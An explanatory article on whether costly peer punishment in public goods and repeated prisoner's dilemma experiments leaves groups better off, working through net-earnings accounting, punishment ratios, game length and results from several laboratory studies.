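# Net efficiency of peer punishment: whether punishing free-riders leaves groups better off, and whether AI agents' punishment should be judged by that test

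## How is the net effect of punishment on a group calculated?

In peer punishment, a group member pays from their own earnings to reduce another member's earnings. Economists and biologists study it as a way for groups to sustain cooperation without courts or police. In laboratory experiments, people use it readily, mostly against free-riders, who contribute little or nothing to a common pool but still collect an equal share of it. Contributions usually rise when players can punish, but the group may still end up poorer because the punisher pays a fee, the target usually loses more than that fee, and nobody receives either amount.

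Contributions show how much a group cooperates, and net earnings show how well off it is. Net earnings are what players earn from the game minus what punishers pay and what targets lose. Contributions and net earnings can move in opposite directions. The net efficiency of punishment is a group's net earnings with punishment minus those of a comparable group without it, and it can be negative. In an early review of the evidence, *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) concluded that sanctions imposed by individuals raise contributions but usually bring little or no net gain. Other experiments have found large gains, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the net effect.

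### The game and the punishment stage

Most of this research uses the public goods game. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) uses a simple version. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide, without talking, how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 to each player, including those who put in nothing.

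That 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member receives for each token anyone contributes. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define it as the ratio of benefit to cost for a player who moves a single token from a private account to the group account. A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the group gets 1.6 back and so gains 0.6. (The two figures match only because of the parameters used here.) Everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. A lone free-rider among three full contributors earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the MPCR is below 1 but the MPCR times the number of players is above 1.

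Punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what the others contributed and can buy punishment points against them. Each point costs the buyer one token and takes *k* tokens from the target, a punishment ratio of 1:*k*. Players who cared only about money would buy no points in the last round, because no later contributions could repay them. By backward induction, standard theory then predicts no punishment and no contributions in any round. But in the experiment by Nikiforakis and Normann, 81 of the 96 players who could punish did so at least once.

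Some experiments have no fixed ratio between what the punisher pays and what the target loses. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), which started this line of work, each punishment point removed 10% of what the target had earned in the contribution stage, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. If the target had earned 30 tokens, the ratio was 1:3 for one point and 1:1 for ten. Calculating net earnings in such a game therefore requires adding up the amounts players actually paid and lost.

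### The accounting rule

With a fixed ratio the sum is short. Take *n* players with an endowment of *y* tokens each and an MPCR of *m*. A player who contributes $c_i$ keeps $y - c_i$ and receives *m* times everything in the pool. Averaged over the group, with $c$ as the average contribution, earnings before punishment are

$$y - c + nmc = y + (nm - 1)c.$$

Now let the average member buy *p* punishment points. Every point that someone buys lands on someone else in the group, so the average member also receives *p* points. Buying them costs *p* and receiving them costs *kp*, which makes $(1 + k)p$ in all. In a matched control, a group that plays the same game under the same conditions except that punishment is impossible, *p* is zero. Subtracting the control's earnings from those of the group with punishment removes the endowment and leaves the change in net earnings per head:

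$$(nm - 1)\,\Delta c - (1 + k)\,p,$$

where $\Delta c$ is the difference in average contribution between the two groups. This is bookkeeping and contains no theory of behaviour. A point aimed at the most generous member costs the group exactly as much as a point aimed at a free-rider. If the two differ in value, the difference has to come through $\Delta c$.

Consider an invented example with the parameters above (four players, 20 tokens, MPCR 0.4, ratio 1:3). Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, and each punishment point removes 4. A point must therefore bring in about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions, now or in later rounds, to offset that loss. Suppose the control group contributes 5 tokens per person and earns 23 per person. With punishment, the average contribution rises to 12, which would give earnings of 27.2 per person if nobody bought any points.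 If members buy half a point each on average, they earn 25.2 and are better off than the control group. If they buy one and a half points each, they earn 21.2, which is 1.8 less than the control group even though they contribute more than twice as much.

Nikiforakis and Normann observed something similar in a laboratory experiment that tested ratios from 1:1 to 1:4. Six groups of four played at each ratio and six more groups played without punishment, all for ten rounds. They reported contributions, punishment points bought and earnings, so the rule can be checked against their data. The groups without punishment contributed 4.69 tokens on average and earned 22.81.

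| Ratio | Average contribution | Points bought, all groups | Gain per head from extra contributions | Loss per head to punishment | Net change per head | Extra tokens per point: needed | Extra tokens per point: obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 8.05 | 300 | 2.02 | 2.50 | −0.48 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1:2 | 11.83 | 256 | 4.28 | 3.20 | +1.08 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 1:3 | 15.87 | 202 | 6.71 | 3.37 | +3.34 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
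| 1:4 | 17.03 | 102 | 7.40 | 2.12 | +5.28 | 8.3 | 29.0 |

The calculated changes agree with the players' recorded earnings to within 0.01 tokens per round. At 1:1, contributions were 72% higher than in the control, but earnings were 2% lower. With so few groups, only the gains at 1:3 and 1:4 are statistically significant.

A harsher punishment point destroys more tokens, so contributions must rise more to make up for it. Harsher punishment left groups better off in this experiment because players bought far fewer points and each point was accompanied by a much larger rise in contributions. But making punishment harsher cannot keep improving the net result indefinitely. Burnham (2014), in *Public goods with high-powered punishment*, gave players a ratio of 1:50. They contributed almost everything and rarely punished, yet still earned less than they would have without punishment. In the four-player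 game above, a single point at that ratio would destroy 51 tokens. The group would have to contribute 85 extra tokens to make up for it, which is more than it holds in a round.

*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) weighs the same gains and losses in an evolutionary model by comparing a population's average payoff with and without punishment. Punishment raises the average only if cooperation produces enough benefit relative to what cooperators give up, and if punishment reduces the target's payoff by enough relative to what the punisher gives up. Otherwise, the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation.

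### Compared with what, over which rounds, on what scale

The natural comparison for the rule is a matched control group if the question is whether adding punishment helped. Fehr and Gächter had the same people play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and varied the order between sessions. Nikiforakis and Normann used different people for each condition. With either design, the comparison must also count the same money in both conditions. Nikiforakis and Normann gave each player in the punishment conditions a one-off 25 tokens to cover possible losses, and rightly left it out of earnings. Including it would have added 2.5 tokens to each of the ten rounds, enough to turn the loss at 1:1 into an apparent gain of 2.

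A group's own first round makes a poor baseline because contributions usually decline without punishment. The control groups in that experiment averaged 4.69 tokens over the whole game but 1.87 in the second half. A group whose contributions hold steady under punishment is therefore contributing more than it would have without it.

Full cooperation is a stricter standard than the control. The groups at 1:3 earned more than the control, but their 26.15 tokens per person were only 82% of the possible 32. One can also compare punishment with another institution, such as rewards or a central authority, and the result then depends on how well that institution performs. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that, in the early rounds of its experiment, groups with costly punishment earned 14.2 less than groups with no sanctions,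 a gap just short of statistical significance, and 28.3 less than groups whose members could express disapproval privately.

The net effect also depends on which rounds are counted, because punishment tends to be heaviest at the start and the extra contributions come later. At 1:1, Nikiforakis and Normann found a loss of 0.48 tokens per round over the whole game, but in rounds 6 to 10 the same groups earned 1.62 more than the control. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, ran the four-player game at 1:3 for thirty rounds. Over all thirty, groups with a single punishment stage per round earned 25.62 against 23.10 for the control, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the last fifteen, they earned 27.69 against 22.67, a significant difference. Late rounds are the right measure for a group that has settled down and will continue for a long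 time. A group that will soon break up should be judged by the total, which includes the early losses.

Nikiforakis and Normann computed a running total of earnings for each ratio, which shows when groups made up their early losses. Groups at 1:4 were ahead of the control from round four, those at 1:3 from round seven, and those at 1:2 only in the last two rounds. Groups at 1:1 never caught up. If the experiment had stopped after five rounds, groups at three of the four ratios would have finished behind the control.

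The scale matters as well. In raw earnings, the groups at 1:3 did 15% better than the control (26.15 against 22.81). But 20 of those tokens are what a player gets by doing nothing, and they swell both figures. Normalised efficiency takes them out:

$$\frac{\text{group's net earnings} - \text{earnings if nobody contributes}}{\text{earnings if everybody contributes fully} - \text{earnings if nobody contributes}}$$

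The net effect can be scored on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes or punishes, and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes. On this scale, the control scores 0.23 and the groups at 1:3 score more than twice as high, at 0.51. The same data show a 15% improvement in raw earnings, so readers need to know which measure a percentage in this literature is based on.

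Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) used normalised efficiency in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* to compare results across 360 experimental conditions. They explain that a simpler measure, earnings as a share of those under full cooperation, is unsuitable for this because it can differ between groups that behave identically. If nobody contributes, the simpler measure is 0.5 in a game that doubles contributions and 0.25 in one that quadruples them, while normalised efficiency is 0 in both. Normalised efficiency can fall below 0 when players contribute little but still punish, and it can exceed 1 if the game also lets players reward one another. It is undefined when contributions are multiplied by exactly 1, because full contribution and no contribution then earn the same.

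An older index looks similar but measures where each player's earnings fall between the lowest and highest that player could possibly have had. Isaac and colleagues used it because they rewarded many of their subjects with extra course credit and did not want a student's grade to depend on which version of the game the student played. In the example game, the highest possible earnings are the 44 that a lone free-rider gets, so a member of a fully cooperative group would score only 0.67.

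Rescaling cannot turn a loss into a gain within a single game, but it can change the overall result across several games because it changes how much each game counts. A loss of one token per person becomes a loss of 0.08 in a game where full cooperation adds 12 tokens, and of less than 0.02 in a game where it adds 60.

### Room to gain, and who pays

Punishment can add little to the earnings of a group that would cooperate anyway, because contributions cannot exceed the endowment $y$. If the control contributes $c_0$ per head, punishment can add at most $(nm - 1)(y - c_0)$ per head. In the four-player game, that is 9 tokens if the control contributes 5, but only 1.2 if it contributes 18. At a ratio of 1:3, little more than one punishment point per round in the whole group uses up those 1.2 tokens, even if contributions rise all the way to 20. The potential loss is much larger, since a group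 at 0.9 on the normalised scale can gain at most 0.1 but can lose more than 0.9. Punishment helps most in a group that would otherwise cooperate very little and where the threat rarely has to be carried out once players believe it.

The net effect on the average member doesn't show who bears the cost of punishing. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, worked out when a punisher recovers that cost. In this model, a free-rider who is punished contributes more, until the extra net cost of contributing equals the amount lost to punishment. The punisher receives a share of those extra contributions for as long as the group stays together. Roberts calculated that in a three-player game where contributions are doubled and each unit spent on punishment takes 3 from the free-rider, the punisher gets back 6 for each unit spent.

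The four-player example gives a different result under the same assumption. Contributing costs a player 0.6 per token, so a target who loses 3 responds by contributing 5 extra tokens. The punisher receives 2 from those tokens and gains 1 after paying for the punishment point. The two bystanders gain 2 each. The target loses 6, half from the punishment and half from the extra contributions, so the group as a whole loses 1 even though the punisher gains.

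A larger group can gain from punishment while the punisher loses. With ten players and the same MPCR of 0.4, each extra token contributed adds 3 to the group's total. A punishment point that leads to two extra tokens adds 6 and destroys 4, so the group gains 2. The punisher gets back 0.8 for the token spent and loses 0.2. Punishers can also lose when groups do not stay together. In one of Fehr and Gächter's treatments, the computer reshuffled players into new groups every round, so a punished player's later contributions mostly benefited people other than the punisher.

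Members who never punish benefit from the same extra contributions without paying the fee, so they end up ahead of the punisher even when everyone gains. Roberts points out that this advantage reduces the incentive to punish once someone else is already doing it. Free-riders bear much of the cost. Fehr and Gächter looked at players who had contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment. With punishment available, those players earned 16% less in groups that stayed together and 24% less in groups that changed every round, partly because they were punished and partly because they contributed more tokens.

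## Why do short experiments often find that punishment costs more than it gains?

Many public goods experiments last ten rounds. In Fehr and Gächter's, some players needed nine rounds before they earned more with punishment than without it. Fehr and Gächter ran it in Zurich in 1996 with 112 students, who knew that each part would last exactly ten rounds. Forty stayed in the same groups of four throughout, and the computer reshuffled the other 72 every round.

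Punishment raised contributions in both fixed and changing groups. On average, members of fixed groups contributed 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it, while members of changing groups contributed 3.7 and 11.5. The difference was larger by the last round. Without punishment, 53% of players in fixed groups and 75% in changing groups contributed nothing in that round, while 82.5% of players in fixed groups with punishment contributed all 20 tokens.

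In a longer 1999 version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter put the first-round loss from punishment at roughly 40% of earnings in both fixed and changing groups. Average earnings without punishment cannot be below 20 tokens in this game, so the loss was at least 8 tokens per person. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from round four onwards and were about 20% ahead in the last round. Changing groups were ahead only in rounds nine and ten, and by about 10% at the end. Those two small gains could not make up for eight rounds of losses, so players in changing groups must have earned less over the whole game with punishment than without it.

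Even the last-round gains were smaller than the contributions alone would suggest. In fixed groups, contributions of 18.2 tokens instead of 3.2 would have raised earnings by 41% if nobody had punished. The actual gain was about half of that, because players still punished one another even though there were no later rounds to improve. In changing groups, punishment used up about two thirds of the last-round gain.

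Changing groups did worse partly because their members never settled on a common level of contribution. Only 26% of contributions in these groups were within two tokens of the other members' average, compared with 57% in fixed groups. Players mostly punished those who fell short of that average, so there was always someone to punish. Fehr and Gächter counted 368 cases of players punishing someone who had held back part of the endowment in 720 individual decisions in changing groups, compared with 125 cases in 400 decisions in fixed groups.

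A weak punishment ratio does not explain the losses. Nikiforakis and Normann cite an estimate that targets in this experiment lost an average of four tokens for each token a punisher spent. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up fixed the ratio at 1:3 and changed the groups in each of six rounds so that nobody met the same person twice. Contributions again rose sharply, but *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) lists the follow-up among four experiments in which punishment reduced average earnings. It lists three more in which punishment made no significant difference to earnings and only one, by Nikiforakis and Normann, in which earnings rose.

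### Punishment in pairs

Dreber and colleagues had reason to doubt that punishment is worthwhile because Fehr and Gächter had studied it in games where players could not build a reputation. Most people deal repeatedly with others who remember what they did, so Dreber and colleagues tested punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

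The 104 participants were students from the Boston area who played in anonymous pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a pairing lasted four rounds on average. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in another. A player who defected took 1 unit from the partner. In the punishment conditions, a player could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Control groups played both versions without the option to punish.

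| Units the partner receives from cooperation | Share of moves that were cooperative, without punishment | Share of moves that were cooperative, with punishment | Share of moves that were punishment | Calculated earnings per move, without punishment | Calculated earnings per move, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

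The last two columns apply the accounting rule from the previous section to this game. A cooperative move adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, depending on the version. Defection only moves a unit from one player to the other, and punishment destroys 5 units. In the first version, cooperation more than doubled, but punishment, used on fewer than one move in twelve, cancelled the gain. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average earnings in either version.

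Short pairings help explain this result. After any round, a pair could expect to play three more, for a total of six moves between them. When cooperation gave the partner 2 units, one punishment had to produce five extra cooperative moves to make up for the pair's loss before the pairing ended, which would require turning almost constant defection into almost constant cooperation. When cooperation gave 3 units, two or three extra cooperative moves were enough.

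In a similar experiment in Beijing, Wu and colleagues (2009, *Costly punishment does not always increase cooperation*) reported that cooperation among university students either stayed the same or fell when they could punish. Without extra cooperation, nothing offsets the cost of punishing. They suggested that cultural attitudes to cooperation and punishment explained the difference from Boston, which is plausible, but students in the two cities will differ in other ways too.

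How far these games' results apply to larger groups is disputed. Roberts objects that punishing took the place of cooperating, whereas in most experiments players punish after they have decided what to contribute. A player in a pair can also answer a defector by defecting, which hurts nobody else. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors along with the free-rider, while punishment can single out the free-rider. This difference limits what two-player results can show about public goods. Roberts also argues that pairs can easily reach full cooperation by reciprocating, but the control pairs in Boston came nowhere near it, so they still had much to gain from punishment.

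In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) also studied pairs, but made some players stronger than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no additional benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate.

### Do people earn less because they punish?

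The title *Winners don't punish* refers to individual players. In both versions of the game, players who punished more often earned less. The five highest earners in the version with the smaller benefit from cooperation never punished. Players' earnings had no clear relation to how often they cooperated or defected.

Part of this relation comes from the immediate loss a player takes by punishing. In the version with the smaller benefit, each additional use of punishment was associated with a drop of 0.042 units in a player's average earnings per round, or about 3.3 units over the roughly 79 rounds each participant played. A player who punished instead of defecting immediately lost 2 of those units, the 1 unit they paid to punish and the 1 unit they would have earned by defecting. The rest could come from retaliation, or from differences between the players or between the opponents they met.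 In the version with the larger benefit, the same calculation gives about 2.3 units, only about 0.3 more than the immediate loss.

Bad luck could also explain why punishers earned less, since people who meet many defectors have more reason to punish and earn less anyway. Dreber and colleagues checked for this by looking at what each player did immediately after an opponent defected. Players who tended to punish at that point earned less than those who tended to defect in return. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but players weren't randomly assigned to punish or hold back. Those who punished defection may have differed in other ways, such as by being quicker to start a fight.

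The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if everyone copied the winners. Players who never punished still met opponents who knew that punishment was possible, and some of those opponents may have cooperated for fear of it. The winners may therefore have benefited from a threat that other players paid to maintain. If nobody punished, the fear of punishment would fade, and cooperation might fall back towards the level in the control groups. The group-level comparison is better evidence on net efficiency, and it shows no clear gain or loss.

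### The ratio and the choice of partners

Nikiforakis and Normann's groups stayed together for ten rounds, and only those with punishment ratios of 1:3 and 1:4 earned significantly more than the control.

The averages for each ratio don't show how widely groups with the same ratio differed. Two of the groups at 1:2 contributed the same amount, 10.53 tokens per person, so their earnings differed only because of punishment. One earned 23.99 tokens and the other 19.12, which is less than the 20 its members would have had if no one had contributed or punished.

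*The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) also varied what punishment cost the punisher and the target, but with partners who changed. Cooperation held up only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and costly for the target, much as in the fixed groups. But the effect on earnings was the opposite, with players earning least in that condition because punishment destroyed more money than the extra cooperation produced.

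A favourable ratio therefore isn't enough. It lets players sustain cooperation but makes each punishment more destructive, so the group gains only if people soon stop needing to punish. Members of a fixed group can learn what the others expect and adjust, but people whose partners keep changing have to learn this again with each new group, as the wide spread of contributions in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups suggests.

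### Early costs and late gains

The value of a punishment point depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose a player buys one point in round *r* of a game with *T* rounds, and the target then contributes *t* extra tokens in every later round. In the notation of the accounting rule, with *n* players, an MPCR of *m* and a ratio of 1:*k*, the group's net gain from that point is

$$(nm - 1)\,t\,(T - r) - (1 + k).$$

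In the four-player game at 1:3, the point destroys 4 tokens and each extra token contributed adds 0.6. If a player buys the point in round 1 of a ten-round game, the group breaks even when the target contributes 0.74 extra tokens in each of the remaining nine rounds. In round 5 the target must contribute 1.33 extra tokens per round, and in round 9 it takes 6.7 in the single round left. In round 10 the group simply loses 4. (The formula leaves out everyone except the target. Other players may also contribute more, either because they fear punishment themselves or because they see the target contributing.)

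Punishment is thus most worthwhile early on, but the group bears its cost before it gets the benefit. In the first round of Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, contributions did not differ significantly between groups with and without punishment, so there was little extra cooperation to offset the cost. At every ratio except 1:4, groups with punishment earned significantly less in that round than the control.

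Players also concentrated their punishment in the first half of the game, buying between 69% and 81% of all punishment points in rounds 1 to 5, depending on the ratio. The figures below, calculated from the published averages, show the gains and losses for each half in tokens per person per round, relative to the control.

| Ratio | Rounds 1–5: gain from contributions | Rounds 1–5: loss to punishment | Rounds 1–5: net change | Rounds 6–10: gain from contributions | Rounds 6–10: loss to punishment | Rounds 6–10: net change |
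|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | −2.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | +1.6 |
| 1:2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | −1.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 | +4.1 |
| 1:3 | 4.1 | 5.4 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 1.3 | +8.0 |
| 1:4 | 5.2 | 2.9 | +2.3 | 9.6 | 1.3 | +8.3 |

(At 1:4, the players' recorded earnings give net changes of 2.6 and 8.0, so the published figures for those groups do not quite agree with one another.)

The gain from contributions roughly doubled between the two halves, while the loss to punishment fell by more than half. The gain grew partly because the control group's contributions dropped from about 7.5 tokens to 1.9. Contributions also fell in the 1:1 groups, from about 9.6 tokens to 6.5, and slightly in the 1:2 groups, but they fell more slowly than in the control group, so the advantage of both still grew.

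One group at 1:3 shows how much the length of the game can matter. Its members earned 16.6 tokens per round in the first five rounds, less than if they had all contributed nothing and never punished. They earned 28.1 per round in the last five. Their average over all ten rounds was 22.3, just below the control, so by that measure punishment had failed. But they were only about 5 tokens per person behind the control in total and had been gaining 7 per round on it in the last five rounds, so one more round like those would have put them ahead.

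A known last round lowers a group's earnings. Contributions dropped in round ten, and at ratios of 1:2 and above players responded with more punishment than in any other round of the second half. Nine of the 24 players at 1:4 punished somebody in round ten, when the group had no later rounds in which to earn back the cost. This loss occurs once however long the game lasts, so it takes a larger share of earnings in a short game.

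It is less certain how much the early punishment contributes to the later gains. Fehr and Gächter reported that in fixed groups, 89% of punished players who had contributed less than their full endowment gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. If such an increase lasted, it would add about 2.8 tokens per round to the group's earnings, so the group would recover the 10 tokens destroyed by a punishment within four rounds. But the review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* points out that this analysis does not control for how much the rest of the group was contributing. Some of those players may have given more because others did, and would have done so without being punished.

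The threat of punishment also raised contributions before anyone could carry it out. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round. They concluded that players still have to punish at first to make the threat credible, which would mean that groups cannot get the extra cooperation without some early losses. The heavy punishment in the early rounds fits that view, although it does not show that so much was necessary.

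If players kept behaving as they had in rounds 6 to 10, even the groups at 1:1 would overtake the control after about three more rounds. Nikiforakis and Normann similarly conclude that a long enough game would leave groups better off with punishment at every ratio they tried. Both projections assume that late-round behaviour would last. Later experimenters tested this assumption by comparing games of ten and fifty rounds.

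## Does punishment pay when groups stay together longer?

Gächter, Renner and Sefton, economists at the University of Nottingham, suspected that ten rounds were too few for the gains from punishment to exceed its costs. In 2008 they published an experiment in which some groups played ten rounds and others played fifty. Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports 69 groups of three, or 207 people in total. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed to the pool paid 0.5 tokens to every member of the group. Everyone earned 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 30 if everybody contributed everything. In some groups, players could spend one token to reduce another member's earnings by three, while players in matched control groups could not punish. All the players knew how many rounds they would play and that their group would stay the same.

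Yong (2008), *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, reported that in the ten-round game, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than players who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the fifty-round game, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. Yong does not give the amount of punishment, but we can calculate it from the accounting rule. With three players and an MPCR of 0.5, each extra token contributed adds 0.5 to the group's earnings. Any gap between that gain and the actual change in earnings must be what punishment destroyed, and each punishment point destroys 4 tokens. In the table, the first two rows are Yong's figures and the rest are calculated from them.

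| Difference from the control, per person per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contributions | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Gain from extra contributions | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Loss to punishment | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Punishment points bought | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| Extra tokens per point: needed | 8 | 8 |
| Extra tokens per point: obtained | 2.2 | 21 |

The net effect of punishment was 7.7 tokens better in the long game than in the short one. Higher contributions account for 3.0 of those tokens and lighter punishment for the other 4.7. Players bought about 16 punishment points each over ten rounds and 23 each over fifty, which is less than 50% more punishment in a game five times as long. On the normalised scale, where full cooperation adds 1, the net effect of punishment was −0.47 in the short game and +0.30 in the long one.

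The long-game figure is better supported than the short-game one. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also report the long-game gain, putting it at 2.98 tokens. The short-game loss of 4.7 tokens comes only from Yong's press account, and it fits poorly with the university's own statement, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), which calls punishment "moderately harmful" in the short games and "highly beneficial" in the long ones. If the true loss was smaller than 4.7 tokens, each token of difference would mean a quarter of a point less punishment.

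Engelmann and Nikiforakis also estimated the difference in earnings between groups with punishment and the control for each five-round block of their thirty-round experiment in Melbourne. The running totals below are calculated from those estimates.

| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in earnings per person per round | −2.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +3.7 | +5.4 | +5.9 |
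| Running total per person at the end of the block | −14 | −11 | 0 | +19 | +46 | +76 |

After ten rounds these groups were still 11 tokens per person behind, and they broke even at about round 15. They caught up because, as in Nottingham, the gain from extra contributions rose (from 3.9 tokens per round in the first half to 6.2 in the second) and the loss to punishment fell (from 3.8 to 1.2). Each condition had only ten groups, and the difference was clearly significant only in the last ten rounds.

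*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports the same pattern. Earnings rose steadily over the rounds in groups with costly punishment, but not in groups with no sanctions.

### Threats that players rarely carry out

Punishment costs a group least when everyone expects free-riding to be punished and therefore contributes. If all three members of a Nottingham group contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 30 and the group earns 90. If one of them keeps everything, that player earns 40 and the other two earn 20 each. Each punishment point costs one token and takes three from the free-rider, so the other two need four points to outweigh the 10 tokens gained by free-riding. If they buy two points each, they finish with 18 tokens each, the free-rider finishes with 28, and the group's total is 64.

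A group that had to do this in every round would earn barely more than the 60 it gets when nobody contributes. If it had to do this in only one round out of ten, it would average 87.4. The threat is equally severe in both cases, but the group earns more when it carries out the threat less often. Gächter gave Live Science much the same explanation, that "punishment just works as a threat" once free-riders know there are punishers in the group, but added that it takes a lot of punishment to get free-riders to that point.

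Punishment is hard to study outside the laboratory. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Guala reviewed fieldwork by anthropologists and historians and found no evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation in small egalitarian societies. In a commentary on that article, *In the lab and the field*, Gächter (2012) argued that punishment should be rare wherever it works, so fieldworkers may seldom see it.

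That is a fair point, but punishment would be just as rare in a society that cooperated for some other reason. In the laboratory, experimenters can distinguish the two cases by removing the threat of punishment for a control group and seeing whether contributions fall. In the field, the best evidence is what people do on the few occasions when somebody shirks. Some of Guala's critics cite Mathew and Boyd's research, which documented informal peer punishment among the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya. Evidence from one society shows that such punishment happens, but not that it is common or that it leaves groups better off.

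Guala thinks people more often discourage free-riding by withdrawing their own cooperation, at little loss to themselves. In theory this works when people expect to interact for a long time, the group is small and everyone has accurate information. The fifty-round game came close to meeting all three conditions, and players in the control groups could respond to free-riders by contributing less. They still contributed 9.6 tokens less than players who could punish, so withdrawal was a poor substitute for punishment here. Guala also finds that communities usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome and lengthen the time over which people expect to cooperate. If so, real communities often have to create the long horizon that Gächter, Renner and Sefton gave their players.

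### Knowing how long the game will last

Time alone does not explain the result, because people who expect to stay together also do better from the start. Yong reports that in their first ten rounds, players in the fifty-round game contributed more, punished less and earned more than players in the ten-round game. Both sets of players had played the same number of rounds by then, and only their knowledge of the game's length differed. A ten-round experiment therefore can't show how a long relationship begins, and projecting its last few rounds forward, as Nikiforakis and Normann did, leaves out that better start.

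A longer game changes the incentives from the first round on. In the Nottingham game, a punishment point bought in round 1 destroys 4 tokens. The group makes up this loss if the target contributes an extra 0.89 tokens in every later round of a ten-round game, or an extra 0.16 in a fifty-round game. The punisher recovers the fee paid for the point once the target has contributed two extra tokens in total. A free-rider who expects to face the same punishers for another 49 rounds also has more to lose by continuing to free-ride than one in a ten-round game.

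Even without punishment, selfish players have a reason to cooperate early in a game. Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) derive it in *Growth and inequality in public good provision* by adapting a 1982 argument by Kreps and colleagues. Suppose a selfish player thinks the others may be conditional cooperators, who begin by contributing and then match the lowest contribution of the previous round. By contributing, the selfish player keeps them contributing and can profit from them later. The minimum probability of meeting conditional cooperators that makes this profitable falls as the game gets longer. In the ordinary public goods game, it is about a fifth as high for fifty rounds as for ten.

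However, longer games do not guarantee that punishment pays. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes a fifty-round experiment in which people played a social dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Clusters of cooperators survived when neighbours stayed the same, but letting people punish did not raise cooperation. Alsobay and colleagues also found that longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate.

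The punishment ratio probably affects how many rounds a group needs to break even. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* makes this point about the 1:3 ratio used in Nottingham, which it calls essentially arbitrary. Nikiforakis and Normann's data support the point, since their groups at 1:4 overtook the control in round four and those at 1:2 did so only near the end. But the ratio isn't the only factor, because the groups in Melbourne played the same game as Nikiforakis and Normann's 1:3 groups and took about twice as long to break even.

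### The last round

Average earnings dropped sharply in round fifty, the last round. Yong attributes this to some players risking free-riding while others punished with impunity. Sefton noted that people punished free-riders even then, when it could bring them no future benefit, and took this as a sign that emotion was involved.

Punishment in the last round is a pure loss to the group, but it may sustain cooperation in earlier rounds. The backward-induction argument, which predicts no cooperation, assumes that nobody will punish in the last round. If some people will, the argument fails at its first step and the threat of punishment remains believable throughout. A group whose members punished only when it raised earnings would avoid the last-round loss, but might never get the earlier cooperation.

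Even if every player had lost 20 tokens in round fifty, average earnings over the whole game would have fallen by only 0.4 tokens per round. Gächter argued that the end of the experiment is a poor model of real interactions, most of which have no announced last day. Yong still found it interesting as an example of what a deadline can do to an apparently stable alliance. For people who work to a deadline, such as a team on a fixed-term contract, the loss at the end is part of the cost of punishment.

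### What the evolutionary theories need

Cooperators who leave the punishing to others earn more than punishers, so if people imitate whoever does best, or if the successful have more children, punishers should die out. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson proposed in 2003 that competition between groups could prevent this. In their model, which the tutorial *Model 11* rebuilds as a simulation, individuals can give up some of their own payoff to punish others in their group. They also move between groups and tend to copy people with higher payoffs. Groups compete, and the members of a defeated group may disband and join the winners.

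The rarity of punishment also matters here. In the three-player example, contributing costs a player 10 tokens in every round, while punishing costs 2 tokens and only in rounds when someone free-rides. If that happens in one round out of fifty, punishers fall behind other cooperators by an average of 0.04 tokens per round. Fairly weak competition between groups could make up for that disadvantage, but it would have to be far stronger to make up for the cost of contributing.

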